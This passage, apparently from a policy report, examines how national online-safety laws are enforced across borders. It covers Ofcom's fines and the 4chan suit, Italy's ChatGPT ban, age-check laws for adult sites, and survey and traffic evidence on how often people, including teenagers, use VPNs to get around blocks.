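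In 2024, Australia's online safety regulator ordered X to remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the video from Australian internet addresses. The regulator objected that people with VPNs could still watch it and asked for a worldwide block, but the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring one. The law required reasonable steps, and the judge did not think it reasonable for Australia to decide what the rest of the world could see. A provider can therefore obey the law while some of the residents the law was meant to protect continue to use the service.

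None of the four laws punishes a consumer for using a foreign therapy chatbot or reaching one through a VPN. Laws on sexual images do target users. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it, and a person can commit the offence at home with a foreign tool. A narrower 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise making and then publishing such images where serious harm is likely.

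### Collecting a fine abroad

Ofcom's record shows that a regulator can claim jurisdiction over providers without collecting the fines it imposes. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Ofcom had started with small services that posed specific risks, most of them overseas, and Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. The figure is therefore a better guide to enforcement against small services, which Swire calls "mice", than against large firms, which he calls "elephants".

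Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs if the company has assets in Britain. Otherwise, Ofcom needs three things that are largely outside its control.

Ofcom must identify a company before it can serve notice on it. Griffiths describes companies that incorporate where the public register requires little information, so Ofcom must hire private specialists or ask foreign police to find out who is behind them. A company that Ofcom has identified can still dispute how it was served. The message board 4chan objected that Ofcom had sent its demands by email instead of using the treaty under which Britain and the United States assist each other's investigations, according to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void*.

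Next, a foreign court has to recognise the British judgment, and for public fines it usually won't. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825. A government that imposes a fine is using its power over the people it rules, and a foreign court that collected the fine would be acting as that government's agent. Courts do enforce foreign judgments that order one private party to compensate another. The main treaty on the subject, the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, makes the same distinction by excluding administrative matters. Governments can agree to collect one another's fines, as EU members have for some penalties, but such agreements are unusual.

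The same principle weakens enforcement between American states. The Constitution requires states to honour each other's judgments, but the Supreme Court confirmed in 1970 that this duty does not cover penal ones. If Illinois fined an AI therapy company with no assets in the state, the company could argue in its home state's courts that the fine was penal. A law that lets injured users sue for compensation may therefore reach further than one that relies on fines.

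Finally, the provider must have assets within the court's jurisdiction, but a chatbot company may rent its computers and keep little money in the country where it is registered.

### 4chan and Ofcom

Ofcom met most of these obstacles in its dispute with 4chan. In April 2025 it asked the site for its assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), 4chan did not answer, and that October Ofcom fined it £20,000 for failing to respond to this request and a second one. In March 2026 Ofcom fined the site a further £520,000. Most of that was for having no age checks to keep children from pornography, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026).

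By then 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that they operated only in the United States, broke no American law, and had a constitutional right to publish what Ofcom wanted them to restrict. Ofcom argues that a company serving people in Britain must follow British law, as a foreign toymaker must, and that its rules do not restrict what people elsewhere can see. According to Mondaq, about 1.4 million of 4chan's 20 million monthly visitors are in the UK, so the site's connection with the country is hard to deny.

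A US court dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' suit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026 without ruling on the merits. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras found Ofcom immune as an arm of a foreign government. The forums had invoked an exception for commercial activity, but he held that it did not apply because private businesses do not regulate websites. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

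The judge also indicated that the shield would probably work. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes his remarks, which did not decide the case. He noted that Ofcom would likely have to collect in the United States. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they need not enforce penal ones at all. As an example, he cited a British libel judgment that a court in Washington rejected in 1995. That case was a private claim for damages, so compensation claims can also fail if they punish speech that American law protects.

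The headline by Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, overstates the result, since 4chan lost the suit and Ofcom has not withdrawn the fines. But on 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, "we won't be able to recover that money." Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that Byrne replied with an AI-generated hamster when Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000.

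The two sides are closer than they sound. Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan on its own networks, but denies that an American company has to help. Ofcom can already ask a British court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment firms and advertisers to stop doing business with it. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom seek these orders solely because a fine is unpaid, or in advance against a site that has geoblocked Britain but could easily return. Byrne predicts that VPNs will defeat such blocks. The blocks would also move the cost of enforcement from the foreign company to British intermediaries.

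Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, describes opposing pressures on Ofcom. Supporters of the act say its enforcement is ineffective, while critics complain that it leads to the removal of lawful posts and burdens small, low-risk forums. Many American politicians see the British and EU laws as overreach.

### Laws that resist foreign regulators

Byrne also promotes the GRANITE Act, a proposed shield law against foreign online regulation, similar to American states' abortion shield laws and Malta's protection for its gambling companies. The original Wyoming bill would have let residents and businesses sue foreign governments over censorship orders and barred the state from enforcing such orders. The bill's history in the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) shows that the House passed it 46 to 12 in February 2026. A Senate committee endorsed it, but the full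 Senate never took it up.

Supporters argue that foreign fines scare American companies into removing lawful speech even if no court would enforce them, so regulators should face consequences for trying to impose them. R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* shares the concern but questions whether a state legislature should act on it and whether private lawsuits are the best tool. The 4chan ruling strengthens the doubt about state legislatures, because Ofcom's immunity comes from a federal statute that Wyoming can't repeal.

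A narrower version drops the suits against foreign governments. *The Diet GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) lists damages of $1 million per violation among the other cuts. The Wyoming Legislature's *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026) is a working draft along these lines for 2027, which no committee has yet approved for introduction. It would forbid state courts to enforce a foreign judgment if constitutionally protected expression was a "substantial factor" in it. Courts often refuse such judgments already, so this would add little. The draft's ban on cooperation could matter more. It would stop state officials from helping a foreign regulator serve papers, gather evidence or extradite anyone in such a case, except as federal law requires. The legislature's staff warned that individual employees would have to decide difficult constitutional questions without guidance.

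Two bills in Congress, a federal GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, could go further. Either would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, according to Byrne, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Neither has become law. Other countries could respond by allowing suits against American agencies, which also regulate foreign companies. Meanwhile, the US government has set up a site, freedom.gov, to help Europeans reach content their governments block, according to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*.

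For AI companies, the protection would depend on whether a chatbot's output counts as protected expression, which American courts have not settled. The claim is plausible for a companion or therapy chatbot, which only converses, and weaker for an AI that issues prescriptions. Child sexual abuse material has no constitutional protection.

### Claimed reach and obedience

Companies may obey a rule that no foreign court would enforce. According to figures Tsai quotes from the politics site Guido Fawkes, four of the fined providers that had not paid Ofcom by October had geoblocked Britain, and three were running unchanged. By Ofcom's count, nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK have age checks. Byrne, who has every reason to publicise resistance, writes that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Platforms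 that did not refuse may not have complied, and we can't tell from Ofcom's count whether the sites acted because of the law, their British revenue or pressure from payment firms. Still, far more companies seem to have changed their behaviour than have paid a fine.

Under the Online Safety Act, the UK claims the same authority over the site that added age checks, the site that left and 4chan. A statute's territorial clause defines which companies a country claims authority over, but a company's response depends on its finances, its suppliers and how much it wants that country's customers. When a company blocks those customers, the text of the law does not show where they go instead.

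## Experiments: what people do when an online service is blocked

To learn where blocked users go, researchers need to know what those users would have done without the block. Governments sometimes create the conditions for this by accident, when one place loses a service that its neighbours keep. Researchers can then compare the change in behaviour in the blocked place with the change elsewhere over the same dates, a method called difference-in-differences. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 is the clearest such case for a consumer AI service, but the most detailed evidence comes from American laws on pornography websites.

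### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

OpenAI cut off users in Italy on 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch. It restored access on 28 April, after responding to the data protection authority's privacy concerns.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the Monash University economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the first days of the ban. They followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They focused on "releases", finished versions of a program that other people can download. Only about 2.4% of users published one on an average day. Over the first two working days of the ban, the Italian rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, relative to the other two countries. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

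On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the economists would have expected without it. Over the week, searches averaged 21 points higher and the use of Tor bridges about 9% higher. The economists concluded that programmers had spent two days finding a way around the ban and then gone back to work.

This explanation is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The fall appears only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and fewer than 1,000 of the Italians did. The effect amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Three broader measures of the same users' activity did not change significantly. The figures on VPN searches and Tor cover everyone in Italy, so they don't show whether any of these programmers used a VPN or Tor.

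Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different result. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. The suggested explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 often wrote faulty code, which beginners struggled to notice and repair, although it may also have distracted them.

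Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period and found that it reduced output. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, and counted the projects they started and the code changes they made or proposed. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the four weeks of the ban, and 8.7% lower in the first week alone. Beginners' output fell the most, by about 15%, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that it rose.

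Part of the disagreement may come from what the two teams measured. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each user did in a week. A beginner who worked on more days but wrote less code would count as more productive in the first study and less productive in the second. The studies also used different comparison countries, and Easter fell in the second week of the ban.

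### How circumvention distorts the estimates

These studies treat everyone in Italy as having lost ChatGPT, but some people kept it by using a VPN. If a share c of users kept access and worked as before, the measured effect is (1 − c) times the effect on people who lost access. If a third of the programmers got around the ban, for example, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 9.6% among the rest. A finding of no effect could mean that ChatGPT made no difference to programmers, or that nearly all of them still had it.

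Bonabi and colleagues recognise this problem. They looked at the first week separately because they assumed that few people would have set up a VPN by then. But VPN searches jumped on the first working day, so many people may have regained access within the week, which would make the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it was. People may also have written less code because they were busy setting up a VPN, which would make the effect look larger.

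In a week-by-week breakdown by Bonabi and colleagues, output was about 8% lower in the first week of the ban, statistically indistinguishable from normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower in the fourth, although the last estimate is only weakly significant. This differs from the steady recovery expected if VPNs had gradually undone the ban.

Some programmers may also have switched to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues disagree, and their account is more convincing because they give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool, did remain available. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. Bonabi and colleagues take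 these figures as evidence against widespread switching, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that Copilot softened the loss for some people.

The Italian studies measure what people produced, so they don't show how many users circumvented the ban, found a substitute or stopped. To separate those responses, researchers have to observe the same people's use of the blocked service and its rivals.

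### Age checks on adult websites

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) studies what people do when pornography sites are blocked. In January 2023, Louisiana began to require websites with a substantial proportion of pornographic content to verify that visitors were at least 18, for example by checking a government ID. Another 24 states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, in every one of these states except Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages, and Ohio, where Pornhub argues that the law doesn't apply to it. The next two largest video sites, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks.

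All three sites are foreign-owned, Pornhub by a Canadian company and XVideos and XNXX by a Czech one. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub complied because it was better known and had already faced a scandal over child sexual abuse material. XVideos and XNXX were among the most popular sites in the industry, so they were not mice in Swire's sense. They relied on doubts about whether a state could successfully sue a foreign company. The laws also generally exempt internet providers, search engines and cloud hosts, so states could not use those gatekeepers against the sites. Florida and other states have since sued XVideos and XNXX.

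The researchers used records from Comscore, a company that offers people rewards such as free software for installing a program that tracks their browsing. The records cover 554,866 computers and phones from 2022 to 2024 and include the time spent on each site. Because the program runs on the device, it still records visits made through a VPN. The device's location comes from details Comscore holds about the panel member, not from the IP address, so someone in Texas who connects through a server in New Mexico is still counted as being in Texas.

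Most other sources would place that person in New Mexico. The researchers would then count one fewer visit from Texas and wrongly conclude that the person had stopped visiting rather than got around the block. If they were using New Mexico as a comparison state, they would also see traffic rise there, which would make the Texas law look even more effective.

Brown and colleagues examined 15 states whose laws took effect before the end of 2024. For each state, they compared the 16 weeks before Pornhub's block with about eight weeks after it, using devices in states without a block as a control group. For Louisiana, they used the date of the law instead. Before the blocks, time on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups.

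By the second month, time on Pornhub had fallen by 54%, while time on XVideos had risen by about a third and time on XNXX by about a fifth. Total time on all adult sites had fallen by 8%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 11%. This fall was larger than in the first month, so there was no sign that use was recovering as people learned about VPNs. The study doesn't show what happened after that.

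### What happened to 100 hours

Brown and colleagues took the hours that people had spent on the 25 most-used adult sites before the blocks and divided them into four parts. Those sites accounted for roughly three-quarters of all time spent on adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 | How the researchers estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| It was already at non-complying sites and stayed there | 50 | Time at those sites before the block |
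| It continued at complying sites, which they attribute to VPNs | 30 | Time left at those sites after the block |
| It moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 | Rise in time at non-complying sites |
| It stopped | 10 | Fall in total time at the 25 sites |

From the first day, the laws had no practical effect on half of the time, because it was spent on sites that ignored them. Users of those sites did not need a VPN and did not have to switch sites. At the complying sites, roughly 60% of the time continued, 20% moved elsewhere and 20% stopped.

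The estimate for VPNs is the least certain of the four. Comscore doesn't record whether a device is using a VPN, so the researchers attributed all the remaining time at complying sites to VPNs. Their figures imply that Pornhub accounted for about 14 of those 30 hours. Pornhub offered no age check in the blocked states, so VPNs are the most likely explanation for those 14 hours. The other 16 were spent at other complying sites, some of which admitted adults who proved their age, as the laws intended.

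Brown and colleagues consider such lawful use unimportant because Pornhub received "the vast majority" of the time on complying sites, but its share was 59% by their own figures. They also classified sites partly by checking them in May 2026, well over a year after the browsing data end. A site that introduced age checks in 2025 could therefore count as complying even though it was open to everyone during the study. The 30 hours are best treated as an upper limit on VPN use. Even so, nearly half of the time spent on Pornhub remained after a complete block, which suggests that many regular users found a VPN worth the trouble.

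Almost all the time that moved to other adult sites went to XVideos and XNXX, and the researchers did not detect a shift to sites outside the top 25. This gives little support to fears that the laws would drive people to obscure and more dangerous sites. Some of the time that disappeared from adult sites may have gone to social media, where pornography is also available. Estimated use of TikTok and Reddit rose after the blocks, but the estimates are imprecise, and the combined changes on the social media sites the researchers checked amount to less than half of the time that disappeared.

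### Who is missing from the data

The laws are meant to protect children, but the panel contains only adults. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about teenagers and found conflicting results. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws affected them less than they affected most people. But use fell more on computers in households with children than in those without, which might mean that children using the family computer gave up more readily. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

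The panel also misses private browsing, such as Chrome's Incognito mode, which many people use for pornography. Private browsing doesn't hide a user's location, so it can't get around a block, but the omission would bias the results if people switched to private windows when the laws took effect. It is mildly reassuring that the researchers found no rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that appeals to people who want privacy. Phones make up only 13% of the devices in the study, whereas Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. However, total use fell by 15% or less in every group that the researchers examined.

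### Applying the harm test

The harm test can be applied to these figures, with hours as the unit. Ten hours stopped (s = 10) and ten moved (m = 10), so the break-even value of k is 1 + 10/10, or 2. If an hour at a non-complying site does the same harm as an hour at a complying one, total harm falls from 100 to 90. The laws increase harm only if the hours that moved became more than twice as harmful.

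The uncertainty about VPNs hardly matters here, because hours that continue as before don't affect the break-even point. A possible shift to social media matters more. If half of the hours that seemed to stop had moved there, s would be 5, m would be 15, and the break-even k would drop to 1.33. VPNs would also matter if they added harm, for instance if a free VPN sold its users' data. If each of the 30 VPN hours were 10% more harmful than before, the break-even k would be 1.7.

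Brown and colleagues did not measure k, and say their study can't show whether anyone was better off. There are reasons to think k is above 1 for some kinds of harm. Pornhub deleted all videos from unverified uploaders after press coverage of child sexual abuse material. If XVideos screens its uploads less carefully, viewers who move there could do more harm to people who appear in videos without their consent. It is disputed whether the original hour did adult viewers any harm, and for children the values of s and m are unknown.

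In this market, non-complying sites had 50 hours before the blocks and 60 afterwards, compared with at most 30 for VPNs, so a state would have had more to gain from acting against those sites than from concentrating on VPNs. Pornhub's owner wants phones and computers to verify the user's age once and pass the answer to every adult site. Brown and colleagues note that this could work even when a person uses a VPN, but wouldn't stop people from moving to sites that ignore the signal.

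Non-compliance is also common among smaller sites. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check software on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, but they describe compliance among adult sites as low. They found the software on more than 500 sites in New York, which does not require age checks. Most of those sites appear to fall under other states' laws, so some companies had extended their age checks to places that did not require them.

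### Why search data cannot give amounts

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws through Google searches. It compared each state that passed a law with a "synthetic" version of that state, a weighted mixture of other states whose searches had followed the same trend before the law. Three months after the laws, searches were down 51% for the main complying site, up 48.1% for the main non-complying site, and up 23.6% for VPNs. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results held across thousands of variations in method.

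The first two percentages are based on different starting amounts, so they don't show whether the gain nearly offset the loss. Suppose a state had 1,000 weekly searches for the complying site and 400 for the other. The first would lose 510 and the second would gain 192. If both had started at 1,000, the gain would be 481. Google Trends doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it publishes only a relative score from 0 to 100. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), warns that this scale can obscure the size of a change and that the data can't separate searches by age.

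A search is also an unreliable sign of how much someone uses a service. Someone who searches for a VPN once may use it every day for a year or never install it. The Phoenix Center (2025), an American think tank, found that the rise in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks. People may have lost interest by then, or they may no longer have needed to search. Google also infers location from IP addresses, so once people in Texas turn on a VPN, their searches may no longer count as coming from Texas.

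People who work with the same search data disagree about whether total viewing fell. Lang and colleagues think it probably did. mlsynth's *Generalized synthetic control*, the documentation of a statistics package that closely reproduced their estimates, says that traffic moved without shrinking. Searches for the general term "porn" rose by about 3 points on Google's scale, which doesn't settle the question, but the browsing records do. Viewing fell by 8% among the adults in the Comscore panel.

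Search and browsing data agree on direction where they overlap. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and time spent on the site fell by 54%, although the similarity may be partly coincidental, because VPN users drop out of the search figures but stay in the browsing records. Searches for XVideos rose by 48%, while time spent there rose by only about a third. Search data can therefore give an early sign that people are looking for alternatives, but they can't supply s and m for the harm test.

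### Access without demand

Italian programmers and Pornhub's visitors lost access to services they were already using. People who have never used a blocked service may respond differently, even if a workaround is free.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports a randomised trial among university students in Beijing. The researchers gave some students free tools for getting past China's internet controls, and tracked what students read and believed over 18 months. Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. The researchers also temporarily encouraged some students to read uncensored news, and these students kept reading it afterwards.

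According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and were more pessimistic about China's economy and government. They passed on a little of what they learned to other students. Chen and Yang concluded that censorship could survive even if many citizens had the means to get around it, because so few wanted to.

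The free tools lowered C, the cost of reaching the service, but most students expected too little benefit, B, to use them. The encouragement let them find out what the benefit was. Restrictions may therefore hold better if they come before a service has become popular. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* cites earlier research which found that the use of circumvention tools increased when China suddenly blocked Instagram, which people were already using.

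Demand for AI is probably stronger than those students' initial demand for foreign news. Bao and colleagues found that scientists in China were using ChatGPT heavily before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public at the end of August 2023, so at first these scientists had few lawful alternatives. Publicity and friends' recommendations can also raise demand, as Chen and Yang's encouragement did. A person in Illinois who has never considered an AI therapist may have little interest in using a VPN to reach one, but a friend's recommendation could change that.

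### From adult sites to AI services

The study of adult sites is relevant to AI because in both markets a well-known specialist service may block users in a state while close alternatives stay open. In Illinois, the main alternatives are general chatbots. The therapy law mostly doesn't cover them, so they can operate legally, whereas XVideos was breaking the law that applied to it. This legal difference makes no practical difference to a user looking for an alternative.

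A legislature should therefore try to find out early what share of use a law can't reach. Suppose that 90 of every 100 hours of therapy-like conversation with AI already take place on general chatbots, and that users of blocked therapy apps respond as users of complying adult sites did. Of the remaining ten hours, six would continue, two would move and two would stop. The break-even k would still be 2, but total harm would be 96 + 2k, so it would fall only to 98 if k were 1 and rise only to 102 if k were 3. Under these assumptions the ban would achieve little and do little damage. The figure of 90 hours is invented, but a legislature could estimate the real one with a survey before voting.

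The split between hours that continue, move and stop is less likely to carry over to AI services. Pornography sites are mostly free and offer similar videos, so a user can switch in seconds. A companion chatbot may remember months of conversation, which no rival can offer, but someone who has only asked a therapy app a few questions would lose almost nothing by asking ChatGPT instead. The ratio of s to m, on which the harm test depends, could therefore differ widely between AI services.

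AI companies can also build stronger blocks than Pornhub's, which checked only the IP address. Bao and colleagues note that users of early versions of ChatGPT also needed a phone number from a supported country, and that OpenAI tightened its controls in July 2024 after detecting continued traffic from China. Extra checks make a VPN alone less useful, but people can borrow or buy access from someone who passes them. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) draws on interviews with Chinese university students, one of whom had shared a ChatGPT account with a boyfriend studying abroad. Another knew classmates who bought access from intermediaries on social media. All the interviewees had also used Chinese chatbots, so people can get around a block and use domestic substitutes as well. The interviews don't show how common either is.

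Italy's ChatGPT ban is probably weaker evidence about substitution now than it was in 2023. Italian programmers who lost ChatGPT had few other chatbots to use, so a VPN was the obvious remedy. People who lose one general chatbot today have many others and may never need to get around the block. A ban on a single product should therefore produce more substitution and less circumvention now than Italy's did, unless the product offers something its rivals don't.

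Hours are a reasonable measure for video sites but a poor one for therapy, because most conversations with a chatbot may be harmless while a single bad reply to someone in crisis could do serious damage. A law that moved 10% of the hours could move most of the dangerous conversations or hardly any, depending on who switched. To estimate k, researchers would need to compare how the old and new services respond to people at risk, which browsing records can't show.

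Evidence is weakest for minors, whom several proposed rules on companion chatbots are meant to protect. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which Australian teenagers reported using VPNs to get around restrictions on social media, but their own panel includes no one under 18. The Italian studies cover programmers, and Chen and Yang's subjects were university students. A legislature therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how many 14-year-olds would stop using companion chatbots if the law barred them from doing so.

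## Traffic measurements: how many people use VPNs, and what restricting VPNs achieves

VPN use is hard to measure because VPNs hide where their users are and what they visit. Public figures usually come from app downloads, estimates of daily app use, surveys or records of network traffic. These measure different things, but news reports often treat them all as counts of people evading a rule.

Download and sign-up figures are the first measurements of VPN use to appear. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some VPN subscriptions in Britain rose by more than 1,000% after age checks began there in July 2025. That percentage means little without the starting number. A company whose daily sign-ups go from 100 to 1,100 can report a rise of 1,000%, but it has gained only 1,000 extra customers a day. Downloads and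 sign-ups can also overstate how many people use VPNs to reach restricted sites, because some people install several free apps before they find one that works, some stop using the app after a day, and others want a VPN for privacy and never visit a restricted site.

Analytics firms estimate how many people open a VPN app each day, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. These estimates miss VPNs that run on a work laptop or a home router. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, found that a quarter of parents had a VPN in the household. About a third of these parents had set it up on the Wi-Fi so that it covered every device, including devices used by children who may never have opened a VPN app.

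Researchers can ask people why they use a VPN, but the answers depend on respondents' honesty and the wording of the question. Network records don't rely on memory or honesty, and they show how much data crosses a border, but not how many people sent it or why.

### Britain after the age checks

Ofcom's figures for VPN use in Britain changed substantially when it changed its data supplier. The first series came from the app-data firm Apptopia, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. It showed about 650,000 daily users before age checks became compulsory on 25 July 2025. The number peaked at over 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to about 900,000 in November (The Independent, 2025). Most of the new users seemed to have stopped using VPNs.

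Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) replaced that series with one from another firm, Similarweb. The new series estimates 1.2 million daily users before the checks and 2.2 million in the latest data, so the lasting increase is about 1 million people instead of 250,000. BMG's report, which the government published one day earlier, described the rise as temporary.

Both series show a jump after 25 July, so the age checks almost certainly caused an increase, but it is less clear how much of it lasted. ISPreview, a British broadband news site, had criticised the earlier figures for lacking transparency, and the newer figures also depend on a company's model.

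The extra million also does not equal the number of people evading age checks. Some of the new users wanted privacy, and any of the 1.2 million existing users could start using their VPN to skip the checks without adding to the total.

Visits to pornography sites are just as hard to interpret. Ofcom reports that estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult services fell by roughly a third. The estimate relies on Similarweb data, which misses people who turned on a VPN before they began browsing, so some of the apparent fall reflects visits it didn't count. But some of the fall is probably real, because 47% of adults surveyed by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, said they had cut down. Many others took the age check, and Ofcom counted over 69 million completed checks on 32 services, not all of them pornographic, in the second half of 2025.

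### What teenagers say they do

In March 2026, Ofcom found that 31% of British 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months. A month earlier, in its survey on age checks for pornography, 77% of the same age group said they had used one at some point. BMG also asked about lifetime use and got 31%, so the different time periods don't explain the gap. Most of BMG's 16- and 17-year-olds received the questionnaire from a parent, which may have made them less frank.

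Far fewer children report using a VPN to get past an age restriction, with Ofcom putting the figure at 5% of those aged 11 to 17. BMG found that 10% had got around an age check by changing their apparent location, but it asked about "settings or tools" to avoid teaching children about VPNs, so some of these children may have used something other than a VPN. Privacy was the most common reason for using a VPN, and 43% of the children who used one said a parent paid for it.

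Many more children avoid the checks by choosing a different service. In BMG's survey, 53% had picked a site, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no age checks. Even a complete ban on VPNs would not stop children from using these services.

Australian teenagers need VPNs even less. Since December 2025, ten social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The law can fine companies that fail to do so up to A$49.5 million, but it does not punish children. Barnes and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents about three months later and found that more than 85% of the under-16s still used at least one of the platforms. Fake accounts and other people's accounts were common, but only 2–3% of under-16s reported using a VPN or a proxy, a similar relay server.

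Molly Rose Foundation's *Australia's social media ban* (2026) asked children aged 12 to 15 how they had kept their accounts. Depending on the platform, 4–5% had used a VPN, while 60–64% said the platform had done nothing to remove their accounts, so they had no block to circumvent.

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure for VPNs, 30%, in a list of common workarounds. The figure appears to come from a question about which methods teenagers had heard of, not which they had used.

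| Survey | Who answered | What the answer measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, February 2026 | British, 16–17 | Ever used a VPN | 77% |
| BMG Research, May 2026 | British, 16–17 | Ever used a VPN | 31% |
| Ofcom, March 2026 | British, 16–17 | Used a VPN in the past six months | 31% |
| BMG Research, May 2026 | British, 11–17 | Got around an age check by changing apparent location | 10% |
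| Ofcom, March 2026 | British, 11–17 | Used a VPN for age-restricted content or features | 5% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Australian teenagers | Apparently, had heard of VPNs as a workaround | 30% |
| Molly Rose Foundation, March 2026 | Australian, 12–15, with accounts | Used a VPN to reach an account | 4–5% |
| Barnes and colleagues, about March 2026 | Australian, under 16 | Used a VPN or proxy to reach a restricted platform | 2–3% |

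These low figures are consistent with the estimate that VPNs accounted for up to 30% of the hours spent on large adult sites in American states with age-check laws. That estimate is a share of viewing time among adults who already watched pornography, many of whom had lost their usual site, whereas the surveys cover all children or all account holders.

Bursztyn and colleagues compared age groups to estimate how many Australian teenagers obeyed the rule. In March and April 2026, 63.8% of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have matched the older one, about 27% were complying. By June, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media* (2026), 92% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used one, and estimated compliance had fallen to 6%. The law bars accounts but not viewing, so some of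 this use was legal. In a study that follows more than 4,000 children and families, eSafety, the Australian regulator, reported that the share of under-16s with accounts had fallen in the first three months.

The researchers attribute the poor compliance to social pressure. On average, teenagers said they would leave only after about two-thirds of their peers had left, and 44% thought that teenagers who obeyed the ban were less popular. This pressure should be weaker for companion chatbots, because a chatbot's usefulness to a teenager doesn't depend on whether friends use it. Teenagers might therefore comply better with a ban on companions than with the social media ban, if companies enforced it. Barnes and colleagues found no sign that teenagers had replaced social media with AI companions. Between 23% and 40%, depending on age, reported spending less time with companions since the ban,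 and 8–12% reported spending more.

### China: few tools and good substitutes

China has tried harder than any democracy to suppress VPNs. *Evading the Locknet*, by Batke and Edelson, cites estimates that about 30% of China's internet users got around its censorship in 2015 and 2018, and 3% in 2022. Part of the fall may be real, because the government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017. But many such estimates rely on small samples or online surveys, or come with no explanation of the method.

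Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that makes censorship and surveillance systems, monitored internet traffic in the Xinjiang region during a trial in 2022 and 2023. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) analysed the company's leaked weekly reports from January to July 2023 for two of the three main carriers. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of all traffic crossing the region's borders and never reached 6%.

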